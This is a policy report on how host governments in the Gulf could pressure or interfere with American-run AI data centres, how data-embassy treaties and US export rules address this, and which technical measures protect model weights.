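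The UAE can also put pressure on OpenAI through investment. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor can decline to invest without giving a reason, so a threat to do so is easy to believe. Once the funds had bought shares, though, they would lose money if a power cut damaged OpenAI's business.

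### Pressure that looks like administration

Most of these costs follow from an open cut-off, which everyone would notice, but a host could apply smaller pressure and blame something else. The table uses the same 200-megawatt hall and 5-cent electricity price as the diesel example.

| Pressure | Approximate cost | Explanation the host could offer | How the operator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
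| All power off for a month | Nearly $400 million | A fault or a national emergency | Ask whether neighbours lost power |
| A quarter of the power off for six hours a day | $25 million a month | High demand for air conditioning | Find out which other large users EWEC cut |
| Electricity price doubled | $9 million a month | Higher fuel or grid costs | Compare the prices other industries pay |
| Permit for the next 200 megawatts delayed by three months | About $360 million of lifetime value | A safety review after the Iranian strikes | Compare how long earlier permits took |

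The price rise costs the operator surprisingly little, roughly 2% of revenue. A host that wanted only money could probably get it this way without threatening anything. If the operator buys its electricity through Khazna, the increase might appear as a higher service charge, and the operator might never see EWEC's bill.

Rationing would hurt a training run more than the table suggests. The operator could slow all the chips together, but if it had to turn some off, it might need to pause and reorganise the whole run. Some rationing would be legitimate, because a utility short of power on an August afternoon would have good reason to protect homes and hospitals first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note doubts about whether Gulf grids can supply data centres without interruption. The operator could limit the scope for abuse by agreeing with EWEC in advance how many hours a year it may cut supply,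 how much notice it must give and what compensation it owes.

Delaying permits may be the host's most effective method. The host loses almost nothing by it, and in the table it does nearly as much damage as a month without power. The redesign would give officials more permits to issue, for new land, tunnels, cables and air defences. An operator would struggle to tell a genuine security review from a stalled negotiation, especially if both were happening at once.

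No public account of the campus describes the UAE using electricity, permits or access to extract a concession from an American operator. That is only weak evidence of restraint, because there is no sign that the first halls are open yet, companies seeking Emirati investment have little reason to complain in public, and outsiders would be unable to detect a delayed permit. In the clearest bargain on record, the United States set conditions. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology.

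## Data embassies: Estonia's site in Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia's draft law

An American operator in Abu Dhabi cannot take over the power supply or the cables, but it could ask the host for a legal promise not to interfere with its data halls. Some governments have made such promises for data embassies, which are data centres in one country that operate, by agreement, under the law of another. Luxembourg agreed to host one for Estonia in 2017, and in April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would offer similar arrangements to foreign governments and companies. The main promise is inviolability, meaning that the host's officials will not enter the site, or search or seize anything in it, without consent.

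### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Estonia runs much of its government online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. It wanted copies of its essential records outside its borders. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia was entrusting terabytes of information about its citizens to Luxembourg. The two countries' prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published the text with the government's commentary in *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017).

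| Subject | What Luxembourg owes Estonia | Gap or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No official, police officer or soldier enters without Estonia's approval | Officials may presume approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency |
| Search and seizure | No search of the premises or data; no court can seize the equipment | None stated |
| Guards | Protection equal to what Luxembourg gives itself | No guarantee that the protection will work |
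| Electricity | Premises "in full working condition" | No clause on power |
| Communications | No censorship or restriction of any kind; Estonia may encrypt everything | After an accident, repairs get the same priority as an embassy's |
| Staff | Nothing | Police may question or arrest them |
| Disputes | Binding decision by three arbitrators | No penalty for ignoring it |
| Termination | 24 months' notice | None stated |

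The clause on guards requires the host to protect the site only as well as it protects its own facilities, although the commentary adds that the building will meet NATO's rules on physical security. If the UAE had owed Amazon the same duty in March 2026, Amazon would have had a claim only if the UAE had protected its own facilities better than Amazon's.

Electricity is the most important omission. "Full working condition" must include power on the day Estonia moves in, and arguably for as long as it stays. The two governments left the details to a separate lease, which may cover electricity more fully. The gap matters less to Estonia than it would to an AI company, because the site mainly holds backups and the government in Tallinn would keep working as normal if the power failed in Luxembourg.

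Under the agreement, if Luxembourg could not identify Estonia's authorised representative, as might happen if another country occupied Estonia, it would have to protect the data as it protects its own archives and hand it only to a legal representative of Estonia. A company might want a similar clause in case it went bankrupt or changed owners during a dispute.

### How an embassy compares

Much of the agreement copies the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on how states treat each other's embassies. But according to the commentary, the Convention does not apply to the site, because a data centre is not legally an embassy. Partners at the law firm Baker Botts warn in Bloomberg Law that relying only on diplomatic treaties to protect a data centre "would be risky".

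A real embassy has stronger protection. Article 22 of the Convention lets host officials in only if the head of the mission consents, even during a fire. Luxembourg's exception is closer to the 1963 convention on consulates, which lets officials assume consent in a fire or similar disaster. This matters because officials can use an emergency as cover for a search. When the US embassy in Moscow caught fire in March 1991, American officials suspected that KGB officers had come in with the firefighters.

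Diplomats are also immune from arrest. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia protects the server room and the data, but it does not give that immunity to an engineer who knows the password. A host country must keep respecting and protecting an embassy's premises and archives even if the two countries break off relations or go to war.

The Convention also gives the host a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy from intrusion or damage. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had breached its duties by failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. Iran ignored the ruling and released the last hostages eight months later, after negotiations. The Convention is hardly clearer about electricity than Luxembourg's agreement. It requires the host to provide "full facilities" for the embassy's work but does not mention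 power or water.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published its draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. A hub would be a whole data centre or a physically separate section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The table combines summaries by Clyde & Co and several other law firms.

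| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | One foreign government | An approved operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of an approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Treaty with a foreign government | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
| Whose law applies | The foreign government's | The foreign government's | For customers' content, the law of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia has approved that country |
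| Immunities | Similar to an embassy's, including for staff | Disputed | None listed |
| Time to leave after termination | Set by the treaty | Set by the treaty | 120 days |

A Private Hub would have "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Luxembourg's agreement does not cover staff. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, writes that the Kingdom would promise to safeguard a hub's connectivity and resources through its treaty with the foreign government, but that Saudi officials could still enter in a fire or a national emergency. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, also lists floods and cybersecurity threats as grounds for entry. Officials could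 use a cybersecurity threat to justify inspecting servers by saying they had to examine the machines to find it.

Under the Virtual Hub model, foreign courts could order the company to hand over or preserve a customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders. An American court could therefore obtain an American customer's data in Riyadh with Saudi help. The Kingdom would keep the right to act if it reasonably considered that hosting the content could harm it or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. O'Connell summarises this as a right to intervene when activity threatens the Kingdom's "vital interests". Saudi officials would make that judgement, at least at first.

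Other reservations apply to all three kinds of hub. Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, and Pinsent Masons notes that nothing in the law may be read as prejudicing either. A treaty could presumably narrow these powers for a Private or Extended Hub, because the Kingdom would owe obligations to another state, but a Virtual Hub might have no treaty to rely on.

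Law firms disagree about which hubs the 120-day period applies to. Al Tamimi & Company (2025) say it applies to Virtual Hubs and that the other two types follow their treaties, while Pinsent Masons describe it as applying whenever a hub arrangement ends, with longer periods possible. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* supports the narrower reading because it says the period depends on the type of hub.

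A period of 120 days is generous for moving data, because a 100-gigabit link running at full speed could transfer about 130 petabytes in that time. Moving the hardware would be harder. An operator with a 200-megawatt hall of 1,500 racks would have to ship more than 12 racks a day through Saudi customs. The law firms describe the period as time to move data and services, not equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new American site takes about 24 months on average, so an operator without spare capacity would wait another 20 months after leaving. Luxembourg's notice period would just about cover the construction time.

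### Whether any hub exists

The draft had not become law when the law firm CMS last updated *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide that was online in May 2026. A Virtual Hub needs approval under the law, so none could operate before the law takes effect. Saudi Arabia could in principle sign a treaty for a Private or Extended Hub before then, but no such treaty is publicly known.

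The UAE is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it agreed with India to explore "digital embassies", according to *What Is a Digital Embassy?*, a post by the Indian exam-coaching company Lukmaan IAS. The post is weak evidence, and the plan concerns the two governments' systems rather than a US company's data centres.

Bahrain already has a law much like the Virtual Hub proposal. A 2018 decree allows foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres to stay under the law of the customers' home country. The decree only settles which courts have authority over the data, so it could not protect Amazon's buildings there from Iranian drones.

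### Police at the door, a power cut and a cut cable

The three most likely forms of open interference would have different legal consequences at each kind of site. The Saudi columns are less certain because they depend on law firms' summaries and on treaties that have not been written.

| Event | Estonia's site in Luxembourg | Saudi Private Hub | Saudi Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police enter to look for evidence | Breach | Breach, unless there is a national emergency | Probably allowed, although foreign courts control customers' content |
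| Grid operator disconnects the site, citing an emergency | Unclear | Depends on the treaty | No promise reported |
| Government has the fibre cut | Breach | Probably a breach, if the treaty covers connectivity | No promise reported |

A warrant would not let Luxembourg police enter Estonia's site, but if they said they had smelled smoke, they could presume Estonia's approval and go in. The agreement does not name anyone to decide whether an emergency is real, so the officer at the door decides, and arbitrators may disagree months later. The exception covers only entry, and the premises and data remain exempt from search even during a fire. Firefighters could lawfully break down the door, but an official who came with them could not lawfully copy a disk. Estonia could complain about the copying only if it noticed, and legal immunity would not help it detect covert access.

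The grid operator could justify a power cut most easily, because disconnecting a large user during a real shortage would probably breach none of these texts. If the shortage were invented, Estonia could argue that Luxembourg had stopped providing premises in working condition, but it would first have to prove that the shortage was false, and Luxembourg would hold the records of available electricity. A security explanation like the one Turkey gave at Incirlik would be harder still to disprove. At a Saudi hub, the government could also cite the reservation for national security.

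Luxembourg's promise on communications is much stronger. An order to cut the site's fibre would breach the ban on restrictions "of any kind", even if the government disconnected the whole country as Egypt did. The agreement allows for events outside both governments' control, such as a digger cutting a cable, but a government's own order is hardly outside its control. The operator of a Virtual Hub would probably be in much the same position as Vodafone in Egypt.

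Satellite links may need separate permission even at a protected site. The Vienna Convention lets an embassy use a wireless transmitter only with the host's consent, and Luxembourg promised to treat Estonia's official communications as it would an embassy's. An operator that wants a satellite dish for emergencies would be safer with the host's consent written into the agreement.

The remedy would be slow in every case. Estonia and Luxembourg each have two months to appoint an arbitrator, and if the panel is incomplete after three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. Hearings would start only once the panel was complete. Based on the revenue estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 200-megawatt AI hall without power would lose about $1.2 billion while the parties were still choosing arbitrators. If the panel found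 a breach, international law would require the host to make amends, but the agreement sets no compensation and provides no way to force payment, and an award could not recover stolen model weights.

Neither Clyde & Co nor Pinsent Masons mentions a tribunal in the Saudi draft. A treaty could add one for a Private or Extended Hub. The operator of a Virtual Hub might have to go to a Saudi court or rely on the arbitration clause in its electricity contract.

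### Whether an American company would qualify

Estonia gets strong protection because it owns the equipment and the data counts as its national archives. An American company could not use an agreement on the same terms, because its chips and models are private property. Patrick Houtsch, who directs Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews that Estonia could have stored its data with a public cloud company but would not have had the same guarantees.

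A Private Hub has the same limit, because only a foreign government may use it. The US government might be able to hire a company to run one for its own agencies, but a hall that also served banks and app developers would not qualify. The regulator CST (2025) says it designed the Extended and Virtual models for "major AI and Cloud Computing companies".

An Extended Hub would be the better of those two for an American AI company because it could hold the company's own models as well as its subscribers' data. Commentators disagree about how much protection it would give. Al Tamimi & Company read the Private Hub's provisions as applying to Extended Hubs too, unless the two governments agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds that the draft implies similar privileges but is unclear, and Singh rates them as "limited". The treaty would probably settle the question,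 so the company's protection would depend on how hard American diplomats bargained.

The US government might hesitate to sign such a treaty because it would be vouching for a private company's conduct in Saudi Arabia. Pinsent Masons say that the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. The right to complain if the Saudi authorities breached the treaty would also belong to the US government. The company would normally have to persuade the State Department to take up its case, and the State Department might want other things from Saudi Arabia at the time.

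A Virtual Hub avoids that problem because the company needs only Saudi approval, but the foreign law would protect much less, covering customers' content but not the building, chips or electricity. It might not cover the most valuable data on the site. If an AI company rents space to store its model, the model would presumably count as customer content, but a model belonging to the company that runs the hub might not.

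An investment treaty can give a company its own right to sue the host country. The United States has one with Bahrain but not with Saudi Arabia or the UAE. An American company could invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, or negotiate for arbitration abroad in its contracts with the host's state companies. Either option would let it seek compensation without waiting for the US government to act, but would not prevent the host from cutting off the power.

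### What supporters say the law is for

Supporters of data embassies do not claim that a treaty can physically prevent interference. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues for enforceable rights of access and promises of non-interference, backed by encryption, spare capacity and rehearsals for crises that include economic coercion and war. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, Swiss State Secretary Fasel compared a planned international framework to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies".

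The strongest argument for these texts, despite their weaknesses, is that law makes interference more politically damaging. An agreement turns a police search of a data hall from a local matter between a company and a prosecutor into a broken promise to another government, which can protest publicly and warn other countries. Lower-level officials may also refuse an order that their own lawyers say is illegal. Luxembourg has a further reason to comply, because it wants to be Europe's centre of digital trust and signed a similar agreement with Monaco in 2021.

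Events in Honduras in 2009 suggest that this works better for preventing entry than for keeping the electricity on. The government that had taken power in a coup cut the electricity, water and phone lines of the Brazilian embassy, where the deposed president, Manuel Zelaya, had taken refuge. The UN Security Council condemned the intimidation and called on the government to provide utilities. Zelaya stayed for four months, and no one raided the building. The government may have feared Brazil's reaction more than the Convention, but it obeyed the clear rule against entry while testing the vaguer duty to provide facilities.

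A company should expect less diplomatic support than Brazil had, and the political damage to the host also depends on whether other governments can see that it has broken an agreement. Much of the pressure that Abu Dhabi could apply, such as delaying a permit or raising a tariff, would not breach any of these agreements. Falsely declaring a grid emergency would breach an agreement that covered electricity, but other governments would see the breach only if someone could expose it. The operator could ask for a clause that an honest utility would lose very little by accepting. It would require the utility to publish which other large users it had disconnected and to let an independent engineer inspect its records within days.

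## What US licences and security standards ask of a foreign site

The US government can set terms for a data centre abroad without a treaty, because companies need permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS can attach security conditions to that permission. The conditions it has published since 2024 mostly aim to keep chips and computing power away from China. Very few address a host's control of the substation.

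### Approval for each site

In October 2024 BIS opened a programme that let a data centre abroad qualify once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to describe the physical security at each location, its policy on who could enter, its network and the companies that served it. It also had to name its customers, report to BIS twice a year and let American officials inspect the site. The reviewing agencies would consider whether the host government had given assurances about "the safe and secure use of the technology". BIS would then set conditions for each approved company by letter.

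Such a letter could have required guards at the substation or a second fibre route. The rule's example conditions are more modest: physical and digital security measures, inspections, a ban on access for people working for countries of concern, and limits on the computing power sold to them. None mentions electricity or the people who build the site.

Applicants also had to keep Chinese equipment out of the "data-center environment". It is unclear where that environment ends, and the rule does not specify whether it includes an exchange outside the fence. This could matter in the UAE, where the telecoms companies e& and du have both bought network equipment from Huawei.

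The rules were also unclear about leased buildings. Approved companies could use the chips only at their "own facility", whereas an older part of the programme, for companies in China and India, also accepted sites under a company's effective control. Hajjaji (2025), in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*, notes that most data centres in the Middle East stand on land held under long-term use rights rather than freehold land. An operator leasing a hall from Khazna in Abu Dhabi might have had to ask BIS whether the hall qualified.

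### The diffusion rule of January 2025

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued a week before President Biden left office, set much more detailed security terms. A site had to have guards on patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The server area could not have windows. Companies had to detect tampering, track chips in transit and report any theft or loss within 30 days. They also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", though a private company could hardly stop the host government's soldiers from seizing them.

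Researchers have described a three-minute attack on an open server, so a 15-minute response is slow. At a foreign site, the responders might also be the host country's police.

The security terms do not mention the grid or the fibre entry points, but they require compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest American security baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. It requires backup power, a second telecoms provider and an alternative site, which are sensible precautions against storms and equipment faults. The backup power has to run only essential functions, so an operator might meet the requirement by powering the locks and cameras but not the AI chips. In the UAE, an operator could presumably meet the telecoms requirement by using e& and du, although the same government controls both.

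Construction workers also get little attention. The vetting terms cover people with access to the data centre. That might include builders still working there, but not the factory staff who assemble its prefabricated rooms.

Vetting also focused on China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for those countries' governments, armies or intelligence services. A technician who had worked for the host's own intelligence service could have passed. Hajjaji reports that Saudi and Emirati rules require companies to employ local nationals in a growing number of technical roles, so an operator could not easily avoid the problem by bringing in all its staff from abroad.

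The rule also limited the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, roughly the scale of the largest models at the time. An approved company needed permission to train such a model outside the United States and 18 close allies and partners. It could run one in other countries if a company from the United States or one of those partners owned or operated the site and met the security terms. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could therefore have held the weights even if the host had built the data hall.

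If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 1-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about half a megabit a second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 15,800,000 seconds = about 500,000 bits a second

Companies approved for worldwide use could have placed no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. BIS wanted to keep most computing in the US or allied countries, but the cap would also have limited how much computing power any single host could switch off.

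The penalties fell on the operator, even if the host caused the breach. If a company failed to meet the terms, BIS could withdraw its approval in one country or worldwide. A host that sent police into a data hall might therefore put an American company in breach of American rules, and could threaten to do so. If either government ended the agreement between them, BIS could also withdraw the company's right to use its approval in that country.

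None of these security terms took effect in practice. BIS (2025) gave companies a year to meet the main ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Terms for the Gulf and the rules of 2026

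The Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states individually. In July 2025, Egan (2025) wrote in *Global Compute and National Security* that the security measures for the Emirati and Saudi deals were still being developed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

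In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company had considered a "vault within a vault" in the UAE, a separate, restricted part of the data centre for the chips and model weights. This resembles the American floors on top of the Soviet-built embassy in Moscow, and would also leave the host in charge of everything around it.

In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. Certain named Emirati parties can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says BIS approves recipients one by one, and that it justified the change partly by the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Any US conditions on the Abu Dhabi campus's fence, substation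 or cables are presumably in private approvals or in the agreement between the two governments. No comparable rule for Saudi Arabia is publicly known.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would use less than a megawatt. The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, ends the data-centre approval programme and removes the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies can now largely decide for themselves which of their models to send to a friendly host.

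BIS also has more power over chips after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts renting computing power above the threshold to a restricted company, it needs BIS's permission for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This requirement covers a change of customer but not a change in the host's behaviour.

Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is local companies reselling chips to China. It also leaves BIS without a licence in which to set conditions on the substation or the construction crew at an American-run site.

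| Rule | Outer fence | Substation and power | Fibre entry | Construction workforce | Hall and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre approvals, 2024 (ended) | Applicant describes site security | Not mentioned | Applicant explains its network and providers | Not mentioned | Access rules and inspections |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (rescinded) | Guards or an alarm | Backup power, through FedRAMP High | Second provider, through FedRAMP High | Anyone with access to the site | Detailed terms |
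| UAE rule, July 2026 | No public terms known | No public terms known | No public terms known | No public terms known | Approved recipients |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | No terms known | No terms known | No terms known | No terms known | Who uses the computing power |

### Security levels and missing standards

Technical standards have also concentrated on theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, which have become the usual way to discuss protecting a model. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop:

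| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

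These budgets do not fully capture a host's advantages. RAND's description of a level 4 attacker includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and a host government has both on its own territory. A small state with a modest intelligence service might therefore be as dangerous to a data hall within its borders as a much larger state would be to one abroad.

RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies. A group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working since 2025 on ways to reach it. But the levels measure resistance to theft, so a data centre could meet level 5 and the host could still cut off its electricity at any time.

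*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, deals more directly with what the host controls. It covers decisions made while planning and building a data centre, and warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. IAPS also expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. It drew on 21 experts and found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. It recommends that the US standards agency NIST lead the work on one, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against attacks by the most capable states. Governments could then make the standard a condition of exports.

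IAPS also says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. If a host company pours the concrete before the American operator has agreed its requirements, the operator may have to choose between an expensive rebuild and accepting the risk. IAPS suggested using the data-centre approval programme to discourage Chinese components, but BIS would now have to do this another way, such as through individual licences.

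*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) divides protection into six layers: hardware and computing, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. The last two are the most relevant to a host. Lee illustrates them with training data, which someone could steal by entering the building or on behalf of a state that wants its own AI. Lee lists electricity and cooling among a data centre's components but gives neither its own layer. A deliberate power cut by the host would probably fall under geopolitics, since the host would not need to enter the site.

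The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, but the standards for them had not appeared by June 2026, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The think tank also found that no legal framework defines what the US government owes a private American-linked data centre abroad if someone attacks it.

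### Keeping the keys in the United States

An operator can limit what a host would gain from seizing a hall by keeping the decryption keys somewhere else. The usual design works like this:

1. The company encrypts the model weights before sending them abroad, so the disks at the site hold only encrypted data.
2. It keeps the decryption keys on secure equipment in the United States.
3. When a machine in the hall starts, it sends a signed report on its hardware and software.
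4. If the report passes the check, the company sends a key that only that machine can use.
5. The machine decrypts the model into its working memory. It has to renew the key before a deadline, or it erases both the key and the decrypted model.

RAND recommended confidential computing to protect model weights while they are in use, and OpenAI proposed in May 2024 that only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt them.

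With this design, the host could not run the model from stolen disks or servers that have lost power unless it also obtained a key. It could still use the chips with other software. A running machine is more exposed because it holds the model in readable form, and laboratory attacks in 2025 showed that a forged or borrowed report can pass the check.

The deadline for renewing keys determines how much a communications failure costs. Suppose the fibre to a 200-megawatt hall is down for three days during a training run, and the hall's computing is worth about $13 million a day, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate:

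| Machines must renew keys every | Time idle | Approximate value lost | Longest a seized machine keeps a valid key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 71 hours | $39 million | One hour |
| Day | 48 hours | $26 million | One day |
| Week | None, if they had renewed just before the cut | None | One week |

A short deadline protects less than the last column suggests, because someone who can already read a machine's memory could copy a 1-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link in 13 minutes. The deadline is more useful against police who seize a running machine but do not yet know how to extract its data.

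A short deadline causes little extra disruption at a hall that mainly serves customers in other countries, because a cut cable would disconnect them anyway. The operator might set a longer deadline for a training run or a service for local customers, especially if it could tolerate losing the model.

Renewing keys takes little bandwidth. If each of 14,000 servers sends a 5-kilobyte report, the hall sends 70 megabytes, which one satellite terminal could carry in about half a minute at 20 megabits a second. The operator could therefore avoid most stoppages with a satellite link, provided the host has licensed it and does not jam it. A second key server in another country would help if the American one failed, but not if the host cut the hall off from both.

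The host may also object to the design, because keys held in the United States would let Washington order the company to shut down the hall, much as the host can by cutting the power. A government that depended on the hall for permits or hospitals would have good reason to want a copy of the keys, but giving it one would defeat the purpose of holding them in the United States. Egan recommends promoting privacy-preserving technology to ease partners' worries about sovereignty. That might reassure a host about who can read its data, but Washington could still have the service switched off.

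### Sending less, holding spare capacity and erasing keys

The simplest way for a company to protect its best model is never to send it to the site. Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and offering partners elsewhere less powerful computing. This limits what a host could steal, but the host could still switch off the machines.

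Waiting before sending a model abroad may be enough. Egan cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. After a 16-month wait, a rival could train an equivalent with about a quarter of the original computing, so stealing the weights would save it much less.

The cost depends on what else the company can run at the foreign site. If a 200-megawatt site could run only older models and customers paid 30% less for them, revenue would fall by about $120 million a month. A large company would probably lose much less, because it could move its older models there and use its chips in the United States for new ones.

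Spare capacity protects against disruption and weakens any threat to cut the power. *Securing the Stack* describes a fully fault-tolerant design that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and recommends backup sites far enough apart to survive a regional disaster. For a data centre abroad, the backup must also be outside the host country. Duplicating the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE would cost about $7.6 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

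A company with sites in many countries could spread the cost of spare capacity across them. If it had ten halls of that size and expected to lose no more than one at a time, it could build one spare hall for $7.6 billion instead of ten for $76 billion. The diffusion rule's 7% cap would have had a similar effect. If a company lost a country with 7% of its capacity, its remaining sites would need to take on only about 7.5% more work.

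The spare chips could run experiments that the company is willing to pause, although researchers would lose that computing in an emergency. *Securing the Stack* reports that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, so finding the capacity at all is the harder problem.

Erasing keys when someone breaks in is much cheaper, provided the operator does it one server at a time. The diffusion rule required protection against tampering, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also favoured it. If each of 14,000 servers gave one false alarm every five years and stayed out of use for a day while someone checked it, there would be nearly eight false alarms a day. Each server earns about $940 a day, so the loss would be around $7,000 a day.

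If an alarm erased every key in the hall, one false alarm that stopped the whole site for a day would cost about $13 million, as much as five years of the smaller alarms. An operator would probably want a person in another country to confirm an alarm before stopping the hall. Confirmation would take time and a working connection, and a host planning a raid could cut the fibre first. The machines would still stop at the renewal deadline, but the host could work on them until then.
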